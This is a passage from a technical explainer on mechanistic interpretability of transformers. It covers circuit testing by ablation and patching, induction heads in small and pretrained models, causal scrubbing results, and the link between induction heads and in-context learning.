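# Induction heads and other crisp circuits in pretrained language models

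## What a circuit is and how one is tested

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal computation. Circuits form during pretraining without anyone designing them, as an optimiser adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text, so researchers have to find them afterwards.

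A few circuits are unusually easy to describe. An induction head copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. A name-mover head copies a name from the prompt to the output, and a successor head maps an item in a sequence to the next one, such as Monday to Tuesday. These circuits are crisp, meaning that each part has one describable job and the parts together carry out a procedure of a few steps. Researchers disagree about how closely these descriptions match what the models compute. The disagreement depends largely on how one tests a circuit, and understanding the tests requires some knowledge of what is inside the model.

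### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the language models that interpretability researchers study are transformers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. A human reader continues with "Mary", and GPT-2 small usually does too.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This prompt has fourteen: thirteen words and a comma. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, which combines a learned code for the token with a learned code for its position. From then on the model keeps one running vector per position, and every layer adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,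 write the effect of layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the stream after the layer, and h′(ℓ) is the stream once the layer's attention heads have added their output but before its MLP has. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of all the components along the way, which lets a researcher ask what any one of them contributed. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the arithmetic.)

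Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. GPT-2 small has twelve in each of its twelve layers. For the current position t, a head computes a weight for every position s up to and including t, then adds to the stream at t a weighted mixture of what it reads at those positions:

weight(t, s) = softmax over s of [ x(t)ᵀ · QK · x(s) / √d ]

output(t) = Σ weight(t, s) · OV · x(s)

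Here x(s) is the stream at position s, d is the size of the head's internal vectors, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. QK and OV are matrices that stay fixed after training. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes from there. Suppose a head at the final "to" puts most of its weight on "Mary" because of its QK matrix. Its OV matrix then turns the vector at "Mary" into an output that raises the score of "Mary" as the next token. If the head attended to "John" instead, the same OV matrix would raise the score of "John".

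The MLP in each layer processes each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which means it multiplies the position's vector x by a matrix, passes each resulting number (a neuron) through a simple nonlinear function σ, and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which heads route information and MLPs transform it or retrieve facts.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final "to" with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The resulting scores are the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. The useful measure for this prompt is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It isolates the choice between the two names because it doesn't change when a component raises every name's logit by the same amount. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference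 of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts of this kind. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

### The circuit as a subgraph

A graph of the model has a node for each component and an edge wherever one component's output can enter another's input. All components add their outputs to the same running sum, so edges also join components many layers apart. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of these nodes and edges.

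The nodes can be coarse or fine. Many studies use whole heads and MLPs, Wang and colleagues used a head at a particular token position, and others use single neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied newer models that each have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLPs, and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. Anyone describing "the circuit" for a task therefore needs to specify the unit.

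Testing a circuit also requires a way to run it by itself. Wang and colleagues define C(x), the output of circuit C on prompt x, as the full model's output on x with every node outside C switched off. This output depends heavily on how those nodes are switched off.

### Ablation and the choice of replacement

To ablate a component is to replace its output with some other value and let the rest of the model run on. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give the options as short formulas. If Z(u) is the component's output on input u, and z̃ is the replacement, then:

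- zero ablation sets z̃ = 0;
- mean ablation sets z̃ = E[Z(u)], the average output over a chosen set of inputs;
- resample ablation sets z̃ = Z(ũ), the output on another input ũ from the chosen set.

Wang and colleagues call zero an arbitrary replacement value. Later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a constant offset, so removing it can damage the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation keeps the offset, but the average of the vectors for "Alice", "Bob" and "Carol" need not resemble the vector for any name. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) relays the argument that zeros and means both take the model too far from activations it could really have. Resample ablation always uses a real activation, but the results are noisy. McGrath and colleagues reduced this noise by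 averaging the effects of replacements from 15 other prompts.

The choice of replacement also determines which task the circuit has to perform. The head that writes "Mary" at the final "to" supplies the information that a name comes next and that the name is Mary. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation over similar sentences with other names removes only the second, because a name comes next in all of those sentences. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that researchers should therefore use zeros if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that predicts a name at all, and means if they want only the mechanism that chooses between names.

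Miller and colleagues show the same thing in a tiny transformer whose workings they know exactly, because a compiler produced its weights from a short program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge runs from the input to the only attention head in use, and the model needs only the position codes it carries, which are identical for every input. Setting the edge to zero removes those codes, so the edge counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation. Replacing it with its value from another input leaves the codes unchanged and the model works as before, so the edge is not part of the circuit under resample ablation. Three automatic circuit search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, which Conmy and colleagues had defined by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges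 and scored all three against the resample-ablation circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

The choice of inputs to average over matters too. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Averaging over prompts like the original would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which identifies Mary as the answer.

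### Activation patching and path patching

Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, a method that copies activations between two runs of a model. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in a known way, such as the original and a version in which Mary gives the drink, which makes "John" the right answer. They run the model on one prompt and save its activations. Then they run it on the other, replace one component's output with the saved value, and measure how much the logit difference changes.

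Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of copying changes what the result means. Copying activations from the altered prompt into the original (noising) shows which ones the model needs to keep the right answer. Copying from the original into the altered prompt (denoising) shows which ones are enough to restore it. Suppose the output depends on heads A and B. If the model needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, while denoising either one alone restores nothing. If either is enough, noising A changes nothing because B still works, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that A plays no part. Backup heads, which contribute more once the main heads are removed, create this second case in real models.

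Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several alterations and what each one traces. Fitted to the Mary and John prompt, with only the three names shown, their list looks like this:

| Names in the altered prompt | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob … Bob | All the names, but not the pattern | Where the model represents the names |
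| Mary, John … Mary | The answer is now John, the second name | The value and position of the answer |
| John, Mary … Mary | The answer is now John, still the first name | The value of the answer, but not its position |
| Mary, John … Alice | No name occurs twice | Components that respond to the repetition |
| Alice, Bob … Carol | All the names and the pattern | All the relevant components |

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors instead of swapping words. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods on the same name task and got inconsistent lists of heads. Neither list was complete, and they concluded that a full account of the circuit also needed manual inspection and path patching, a finer tool.

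The reason is that ordinary patching changes the input of every later component at once. If patching head A shifts the answer, A may act on the logits directly, or a later head B may read A's output and pass it on. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates these cases by sending the changed output along chosen connections only. It takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
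2. Run the altered prompt and save all activations.
3. Run the original prompt again with head A set to its value from the altered prompt and all other heads held at their original values. Record what the chosen receiver, such as head B or the final vector, would now take in.
4. Run the original prompt once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it run normally, and measure the logit difference.

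Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every route from A to the receiver that passes through another head. The MLPs are not held fixed, so a route that passes only through them still counts as direct. A researcher can work backwards from the logits, one receiver at a time, to find the circuit's edges as well as its nodes.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues test a candidate circuit C in a model M against three criteria. F(C) is the average logit difference when only C is running, and F(M) is the same average for the whole model. The symbol ∖ means "without".

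A circuit is faithful if it performs like the full model, meaning that the gap |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Here F is the logit difference, M is the full model and C is the circuit. Many papers instead report F(C)/F(M) as a percentage, which is the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical parallel circuits, C₁ and C₂, each able to produce the answer alone. C₁ by itself is perfectly faithful. Completeness tests for the omission by requiring the circuit and the model to perform similarly when the same nodes are removed from both. For every set K of nodes in C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. If the proposed circuit C is C₁ and K is all of it, the circuit has no nodes left and scores about zero, while the model still has C₂ and scores as well as before.

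The whole model, taken as its own circuit, is both faithful and complete, so a third test, minimality, is needed to rule out circuits with unnecessary nodes. It requires that for each node v in C there is some set K of other nodes in C for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. The test removes K because redundancy can hide a node's effect. In the two-circuit model, removing one node of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ is intact, but destroys the behaviour once C₂ is gone.

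"Small" and "large" have no agreed thresholds, and nobody can check completeness in full for a circuit of substantial size, since even 26 nodes have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues instead tested random subsets, whole groups of similar heads, and subsets that a greedy search chose to make the gap as wide as possible. A circuit that passes on random subsets may fail on those the greedy search finds, so the strength of a completeness claim depends on the quality of the search.

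### Algorithms and heuristics

The three criteria measure whether researchers have found the right components, not whether those components carry out a correct procedure, since a model that follows a flawed shortcut has a circuit for the shortcut. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a heuristic for the task of deciding which of two quantities is larger. Let g be the correct rule. A comparison rule f, based on simple cues, is a heuristic if f(q₁, q₂) ≠ g(q₁, q₂) for at least one pair of quantities (q₁, q₂), whereas an algorithm for the task agrees with g on every pair.

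Given 110 cm and 1.2 m, the rule "pick the larger number" wrongly selects 110 cm. "Pick the larger unit" correctly selects 1.2 m, but it would also select 1.2 m over 500 cm. Both rules are heuristics that do well on many pairs. Sasaki and colleagues also define heuristic aggregation, a weighted sum of such cues, A = Σ wⱼcⱼ, and conclude that such sums describe the models' comparisons better than exact unit conversion does.

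A procedure that adds up cues can still be exact. When comparing two quantities, the logarithm of the ratio of their numbers plus the logarithm of the ratio of their units is positive exactly when the first quantity is larger, so with equal weights and full precision the sum is the correct rule. It becomes a heuristic if the weights are unequal or if each cue records only which side is larger, not by how much. A procedure is exact if it agrees with g over the whole domain, but it is easy to define that domain too narrowly. For example, "pick the larger number" is always right on a test set where every quantity is in centimetres, but it can fail when the units differ.

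The name task has the same problem. The rule "output the first name" correctly gives "Mary" for the running prompt but fails when John comes first, which is why Wang and colleagues used both orders. The rule "output the name that occurs only once" works in both orders but fails if an extra sentence mentions Mary again. Under a strict reading of the definition, a single wrong answer makes a procedure a heuristic, and hardly any trained network would avoid that label. In practice, it is more useful to test whether the errors are systematic, occurring where a particular shortcut would produce them.

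### Five questions to ask of a circuit

Putting the tests and the definition together gives five questions for any circuit that researchers propose.

1. Can the procedure be stated? A list of important heads is not yet an explanation. Someone has to say what each head reads, what it writes and how the steps produce the answer.
2. Does it cover every input that the rule covers? This is the question of algorithm or heuristic, and it takes inputs beyond the templates on which researchers found the circuit.
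3. Is the circuit sufficient alone? Faithfulness measures this, relative to a stated ablation and a stated set of prompts.
4. Does removing it break the behaviour? Taking out any large group of components does some harm, so Li and Subramani compare the accuracy left after removing the circuit with the accuracy left after removing an equally large random set of the same kinds of component. A behaviour that survives the removal may point to a wrong circuit, or to self-repair, in which later components change their output and make up part of the loss.
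5. Does it recur in other models? Layer and head numbers mean nothing outside the model they come from, so researchers have to look for components that play the same roles and repeat the interventions on them.

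## The induction circuit in two-layer models (2021)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic (2021), first described induction heads. The group studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. In models this small, a researcher can multiply out the weights and see what each path through the network does. The induction heads appeared in the second layer of the two-layer models. Large models also contain many induction heads, but the mechanism is easiest to see in small ones.

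Suppose a model is given the prompt "Mr Dursley met Mrs Durs", and its tokeniser splits the surname into "D", "urs" and "ley". The next token should be "ley". The model can predict this even if the name never occurred in its training data, because "ley" follows "urs" earlier in the prompt.

### Matching and copying

The circuit needs one head in each layer. The first-layer head, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that position's token into the current position's residual stream. The residual stream at "ley" then contains information about both "ley" and the token before it, "urs".

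The second-layer head is the induction head. At the second "urs", it scores each earlier position by how well its record of the preceding token matches "urs". The record at "ley" matches, so the head attends to "ley", and its OV matrix raises the logit of "ley". The previous-token head has already moved the information one position to the right, so the induction head can attend to "ley" directly without first finding the earlier "urs".

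Here is what both heads do over the whole prompt, with a special start token at position 0:

| Position | Token | Record of the previous token | Induction head attends to | Token it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | none | start | none |
| 1 | Mr | start | start | none |
| 2 | D | Mr | start | none |
| 3 | urs | D | start | none |
| 4 | ley | urs | start | none |
| 5 | met | ley | start | none |
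| 6 | Mrs | met | start | none |
| 7 | D | Mrs | position 3 (record: D) | urs |
| 8 | urs | D | position 4 (record: urs) | ley |

No token repeats up to position 6, so the head attends to the start token, where it reads a vector too small to affect the prediction much. If the text continues with "ley", the head will next attend to position 5 and promote "met", even though "Mr Dursley met Mrs Dursley met" is an unlikely sentence. The circuit predicts that the text will repeat itself, and other parts of the model have to outweigh it when the text doesn't.

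### The QK and OV expressions

A head computes a query from the current position t and a key from each candidate position s, and the attention score is their product. It also computes a value from each position, which is what it copies. Let e(s) be the vector of the token at position s. If we ignore position codes, layer normalisation and the other heads, and assume that the previous-token head puts all its weight on s−1, the stream after the first layer is

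x(s) = e(s) + OV₁ · e(s−1)

The induction head's score is x(t)ᵀ · QK₂ · x(s), up to the constant 1/√d. Substituting the expression for x on both sides gives four terms:

| Term | What it compares |
|---|---|
| e(t)ᵀ · QK₂ · e(s) | The current token with the token at s |
| e(t)ᵀ · QK₂ · OV₁ · e(s−1) | The current token with the token before s |
| (OV₁ · e(t−1))ᵀ · QK₂ · e(s) | The previous token with the token at s |
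| (OV₁ · e(t−1))ᵀ · QK₂ · OV₁ · e(s−1) | The previous token with the token before s |

Induction depends on comparing the current token with the token before s. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the first head's output enters the second head through its key. In Q-composition the output enters through the query, and in V-composition it enters through the value.

Two matrices summarise the circuit. E has one column for each token's vector, and U turns the final stream into logits:

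match matrix = Eᵀ · QK₂ · OV₁ · E

copy matrix = U · OV₂ · E

Each matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In an ideal induction head, the largest entries of both matrices lie on the diagonal. A token then matches itself better than it matches any other token, and attending to a token raises that token's logit more than any other logit.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues looked at the eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a weighted combination of tokens that the matrix only rescales, and if its eigenvalue is positive, the combination raises its own score. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. For every induction head in their model, the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive.

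The signs of the eigenvalues are separate evidence from the strong K-composition that the researchers used to pick out these heads, because a product of matrices can be large and still have mostly negative eigenvalues. However, the eigenvalue measure only shows copying on average, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some individual tokens.

The behavioural test is easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues fed the model a sequence of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times, so the model could not rely on what it had learned about which words go together. The induction heads still attended to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, as the theory predicts.

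The model was more complicated than first reported. The original diagram showed K-composition with a single first-layer head and no other significant composition. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the software that produced it. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, which would let them match on more than one token.

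### How sharply the head attends

Softmax never gives a position exactly zero weight, so the head's output always includes a little of what it reads at non-matching positions. If one position among n scores Δ above all the others, which are equal, its share of the attention is

weight = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

Among 20 positions, if the matching position's attention score leads the others by 6, it receives 403.4 / (403.4 + 19), or about 0.955, of the attention. With a lead of 3, it receives 20.1 / (20.1 + 19), or about 0.51, so nearly half of the attention goes to positions that don't match.

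The match needs a larger lead in longer texts. Among 1,000 positions, a lead of 6 gives it only 0.29 of the attention, and it would need a lead of about 9.9 to keep 0.95. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the length, which is slow enough that a trained head can still produce it.

If the current token has occurred several times before, the head splits its attention among the matches, because the match term gives them all the same score. With two matches among 20 positions, each scoring 6 above the rest, each match gets about 0.49 of the attention. If different tokens followed the two earlier occurrences, the head promotes both. Unless position codes favour some matches over others, a basic induction head therefore promotes each continuation roughly in proportion to how often it has occurred, rather than returning only the most recent one.

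### Why one attention layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at each position depends only on the token there and the position number. The key for the "ley" that followed "urs" contains no information about the preceding token, so a head cannot use the fact that it followed "urs" to select it.

An attention head in a one-layer model can learn what Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram, a rule of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, raise the probability of C". Much of this is crude copying, and 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models mainly copied. But such a head copies a token only where training statistics make it plausible, so it may complete "Dursley" if the name was common in the training data but will fail on random tokens. The rules also interfere with each other, because the head's QK matrix relates A to B while its OV matrix relates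 A to C. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a general limit. Their task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision solves it for all inputs of length n, then the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to n. The proof turns such a transformer into a way for two people to communicate:

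1. Alice holds k bits, f₁ to f_k. Bob holds an index i and must find out the bit f_i from a single message. Alice doesn't know i, so in general her message needs at least k bits.
2. They form the sequence e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?, where Bob sets e_i to "?" and every other e to 0. The final "?" has one earlier occurrence, directly before f_i, so the right output is f_i.
3. In a single layer, what each token contributes to a head's output at the last position depends only on that token, its position and the final "?". Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her own tokens and send Bob the totals, which take about mp bits for each head.
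4. Bob adds the contributions of his tokens and reads off the answer. Alice's message had about hmp bits, and it cannot have had fewer than k, which is roughly half of n.

The third step fails when there is a second layer, because the previous-token head writes Bob's e_i into the stream at f_i, and Alice can no longer compute her own token's contribution without knowing Bob's index. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of n. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that no single-layer transformer whose size is independent of the input length can compute induction.

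This limit concerns very long inputs. A single layer with GPT-2 small's 12 heads and 768 dimensions, at 16 bits per number, has an hmp of about 147,000, so the theorem doesn't rule out that it could solve the task on inputs of a few thousand tokens. Training might not find such a solution, however. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues, who found it hard to train one-layer transformers on an induction task but succeeded with two layers.

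Chains of lookups are harder still. In the sequence "b c a b a", a lookup from the final "a" gives "b", and a second lookup from that "b" gives "c". *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a one-layer attention-only transformer with k heads cannot perform k + 1 such lookups in a row.

### Testing the description by causal scrubbing

None of this shows that a trained two-layer model uses only the simple circuit. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 series of posts by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a demanding way to check. A proposed explanation implies that some activations don't matter for the behaviour. The researcher applies resample ablation to all of these activations at once and measures how well the model still performs.

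*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied the method to an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. It identified two induction heads and one previous-token head from their attention patterns, and tested them on web text at tokens where induction improves on simple word-pair statistics. The model's loss (its average prediction error) on these tokens was 0.160. When the induction heads received a different text from the rest of the model, the loss rose to 0.213. An explanation's score is the share of this 0.053 gap that it recovers.

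The simple description makes three claims. The query comes only from the current token's vector, the key only from the previous-token head's record of the preceding token, and the value only from the attended token's vector. Together they recovered 35% of the gap, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then refined the description, testing each version on the query, key and value separately and on all three at once:

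| Description | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple description | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, with attention weights taken from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. As 1, but query and key can use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. As 2, but the previous-token head and three other heads run without restriction | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
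| 4. As 2, but for the query those three heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. As 4, plus a rule for places where the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Version 3 has the highest recovery score, but it is the least specific because it leaves four heads unexplained. Versions 4 and 5 are more specific and score slightly lower.

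The 35% figure makes the simple description look worse than it is, because it combines three partly correct claims, about the query, key and value, whose errors seem to compound. In every row, the combined score is within about 1.5 percentage points of the product of the three separate scores (for example, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36).

The refinements also corrected different kinds of mistakes. The first raised the score by 27 points by accounting for the many first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token. These heads add a transformed copy of the token to the residual stream, and the induction heads read this copy along with the original. The induction heads still match the same token, but they get its identity through more paths than the simple description includes. The fourth version makes a similar correction for three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of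 the current token. Since all copies have the same token vector, these heads produce almost the same output as they would by attending to the current token alone.

Letting the heads use three tokens changed the procedure and raised the score by another 14 points. The heads seem to respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" do in the running example. Adding the refinements in a different order could have divided the gains differently, but on these figures most of the missing performance came from misdescribing how information travels, and a smaller part from misdescribing what the heads match.

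Before revealing the result, Redwood's researchers asked some of the people who wrote Anthropic's follow-up paper on induction heads to guess it, and their guesses were roughly right. The scores would be lower on ordinary text, because the test set contains only tokens for which induction is especially useful.

### Soft matching and n-gram statistics

If induction heads match on more than one token, there will be cases where only some of the tokens match. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens in these cases for small transformers trained on Markov chains of order k, artificial sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last k tokens. Two layers are enough for any k, as *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) also proves.

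In D'Angelo and colleagues' construction, the first layer has k heads, which copy the tokens one, two and up to k places back. A single second-layer head compares the k most recent tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position s. For each place r at which they agree, it adds a number β_r to the score. If o(s) is the total for position s, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, the model predicts token m with probability

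P(m) = [ e^κ/|V| + Σ e^o(s) over positions s that hold m ] / [ e^κ + Σ e^o(s) over all positions s ]

The parameter κ sets the attention that goes to the start token. Without a start token, the e^κ terms disappear.

With k = 2 and both β's set to 3, a full match scores 6 and a match on one token scores 3. Suppose the tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and "nurse" into "n", "urs" and "e". "Dursley" has appeared once and "nurse" four times, the two most recent tokens are "D" and "urs", and 15 other positions match neither. The position after the earlier "D urs" has a weight of about 403 (e^6), the four positions after "n urs" have about 20 each (e^3), and the others have 1 each. So "ley" gets about 81% of the attention and "e" about 16%. A head that matched only on "urs" would give "e" four times as much attention as "ley".

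If Dursley had not appeared before, and the text had 16 unrelated positions instead, the four positions after "n urs" would together get 83% of the attention. The head uses the shorter match without needing a separate rule. As the β's grow, the behaviour approaches strict counting, in which only full matches matter if there are any.

Statisticians used similar methods long before transformers. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting what followed the last few words, so it predicts poorly when that exact sequence is rare. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing addresses this by mixing predictions from longer and shorter contexts in fixed proportions. The induction head also mixes predictions, but in proportions that depend on how many matches of each kind the text contains. It can also use contexts that match on an older token but differ on the most recent one.

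The start token supplies a second kind of smoothing. In the construction, attending to it adds the same small amount to every token's total, as if the text had contained a few extra occurrences of each continuation. These extra occurrences are called pseudo-counts. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, and a context has occurred twice with the same token following both times. Strict counting gives that token a probability of 1 and the others 0. Adding one pseudo-count per token changes these probabilities to 3/7 and 1/7 each.

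D'Angelo and colleagues tested their account with k = 2 and five tokens. They compared a hand-built model with trained ones, including a standard transformer with MLPs. When each context's probabilities were independent of the others', pseudo-counts were optimal, and trained models with a start token came close to that optimum. When contexts ending in the same token had related probabilities, the trained models blended full and partial matches and beat every fixed pseudo-count. The hand-built model did as well as the trained ones with only two adjustable numbers, β₁ and β₂. The trained models also gave more weight to a match on the most recent token, which was more informative in that data. D'Angelo and colleagues leave natural text and large models to later work and don't prove that the learned weights are optimal.

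Whether soft matching makes the induction head a richer algorithm or a less clean one depends on the task. If the task is to copy the token that followed the last exact match, soft matching is a heuristic. With the numbers above, 21 mentions of a nurse would outweigh one mention of Dursley, and the head would promote "e" after "D urs". But language models learn to predict text, and partial matches are often good evidence when exact matches are rare, so soft matching is the better procedure for that task. It is still crisp in the small Markov models, where the first layer copies recent tokens, the second compares them, and a single formula gives the result.

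In the model that Redwood's researchers studied, the previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token, and smoothing doesn't explain the exceptions. In "I've", where a curly apostrophe takes up two tokens, the head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". After "a" or "an" it often attends two tokens back, and at a full stop it attends more to the full stop itself. A rough rule for a few of these cases improved the key score from 91% to 94%, and the researchers say the rule misses many others.

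## Induction heads in pretrained models and their share of in-context learning (2022 to 2026)

In a two-layer model without MLPs, a researcher can identify an induction head by multiplying out the weights. MLPs make this arithmetic much harder, and ordinary language models have an MLP in every layer. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour and looked for them in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They also proposed that these heads produce most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its prompt without changing its weights. In-context learning is commonly measured in two ways, and later experiments largely support the proposal for one measure and count against it for the other.

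### Detecting an induction head

Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads using repeated random tokens, as Elhage and colleagues did with their two-layer models. The test checks for two properties: prefix matching, which means attending to the token that induction would predict, and copying, which means raising the logit of the attended token.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, turn prefix matching into a number between 0 and 1. They draw 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, and repeat them as r′₁ to r′₅₀. If a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the attention weight from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first, then

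induction score = (1/50) Σ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

For example, in "kite seven of blue kite seven of blue", the second "kite" should attend to the first "seven". The score is averaged over 1,000 sequences.

This score covers only the QK circuit, so a head can do well on it without copying anything. Olsson and colleagues scored copying separately. Here are both scores for three heads in their largest model, which has 40 layers:

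| What the head appears to do | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Copies repeated text word for word | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translates between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches abstract patterns | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Judged by attention alone, the translation head is a better induction head than the literal copier, although it copies much less.

Neither score identifies the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a method that needs no previous-token head. A head in an earlier layer attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's position code. The induction head shifts the code forward by one and attends to the resulting position. In "Mr Dursley met Mrs Durs", the earlier head copies the code for position 3, where "urs" first occurs, and the induction head attends to position 4, which holds "ley". The induction head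 behaves as it would with a previous-token head, but it receives the information through its query instead of its key.

### Later-token loss and few-shot accuracy

Researchers use "in-context learning" for two abilities and measure each in its own way. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the start. Written so that a larger number means more in-context learning, their measure is

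later-token gain = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

averaged over many texts. They measure loss in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50 (e^0.4 is 1.49).

The gain is a difference between two losses, so it can rise when a model gets worse. If damage to a model raises its loss from 3.0 to 3.3 at token 50 and from 2.6 to 2.8 at token 500, the gain grows from 0.4 to 0.5. Olsson and colleagues saw this effect when removing most of the non-induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning. They explain that context can make up for some of the lost predictions.

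Few-shot accuracy measures whether a model can pick up a task from examples. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:", it should continue with "Nairobi". This task is abstractive, meaning that the answer doesn't appear in the prompt, as it would in an extractive task. A literal induction head at the last colon would match the earlier colons and promote "Paris" and "Tokyo", which are both wrong. To account for performance on abstractive tasks, induction heads would have to do something more general than copy tokens.

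### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Most were small, with 1 to 6 layers, and the researchers saved 200 snapshots of each. The six larger models had 4 to 40 layers, and the researchers had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each.

Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the later-token gain in the models with more than one layer jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models didn't develop the heads or much of a gain. The training loss also has a bump in this window, which Olsson and colleagues call a phase change.

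They compared predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* from before and after the window and found two changes that induction would cause. The model had become much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It had become worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

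The timing alone doesn't show that the heads cause the gain. More than 75% of the final gain forms during the window, but Olsson and colleagues warn against crediting induction heads with all of it. Models may learn at this point to make heads in different layers work together, which would enable induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time. There are also few snapshots of the large models, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising.

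The gain on later tokens is puzzlingly similar across model sizes, at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The large models predict better at every position, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts.

### The strong hypothesis and the evidence for it

Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads might be "the mechanism for the actual majority of all in-context learning" in large transformers. Their claim covers both literal induction, which completes [A][B] … [A] with [B], and a fuzzy form, which completes [A\*][B\*] … [A] with [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. If A and A\* are the same word in English and French, for example, the fuzzy form translates. They give six arguments, beginning with the timing of the phase change, and call their evidence preliminary and indirect.

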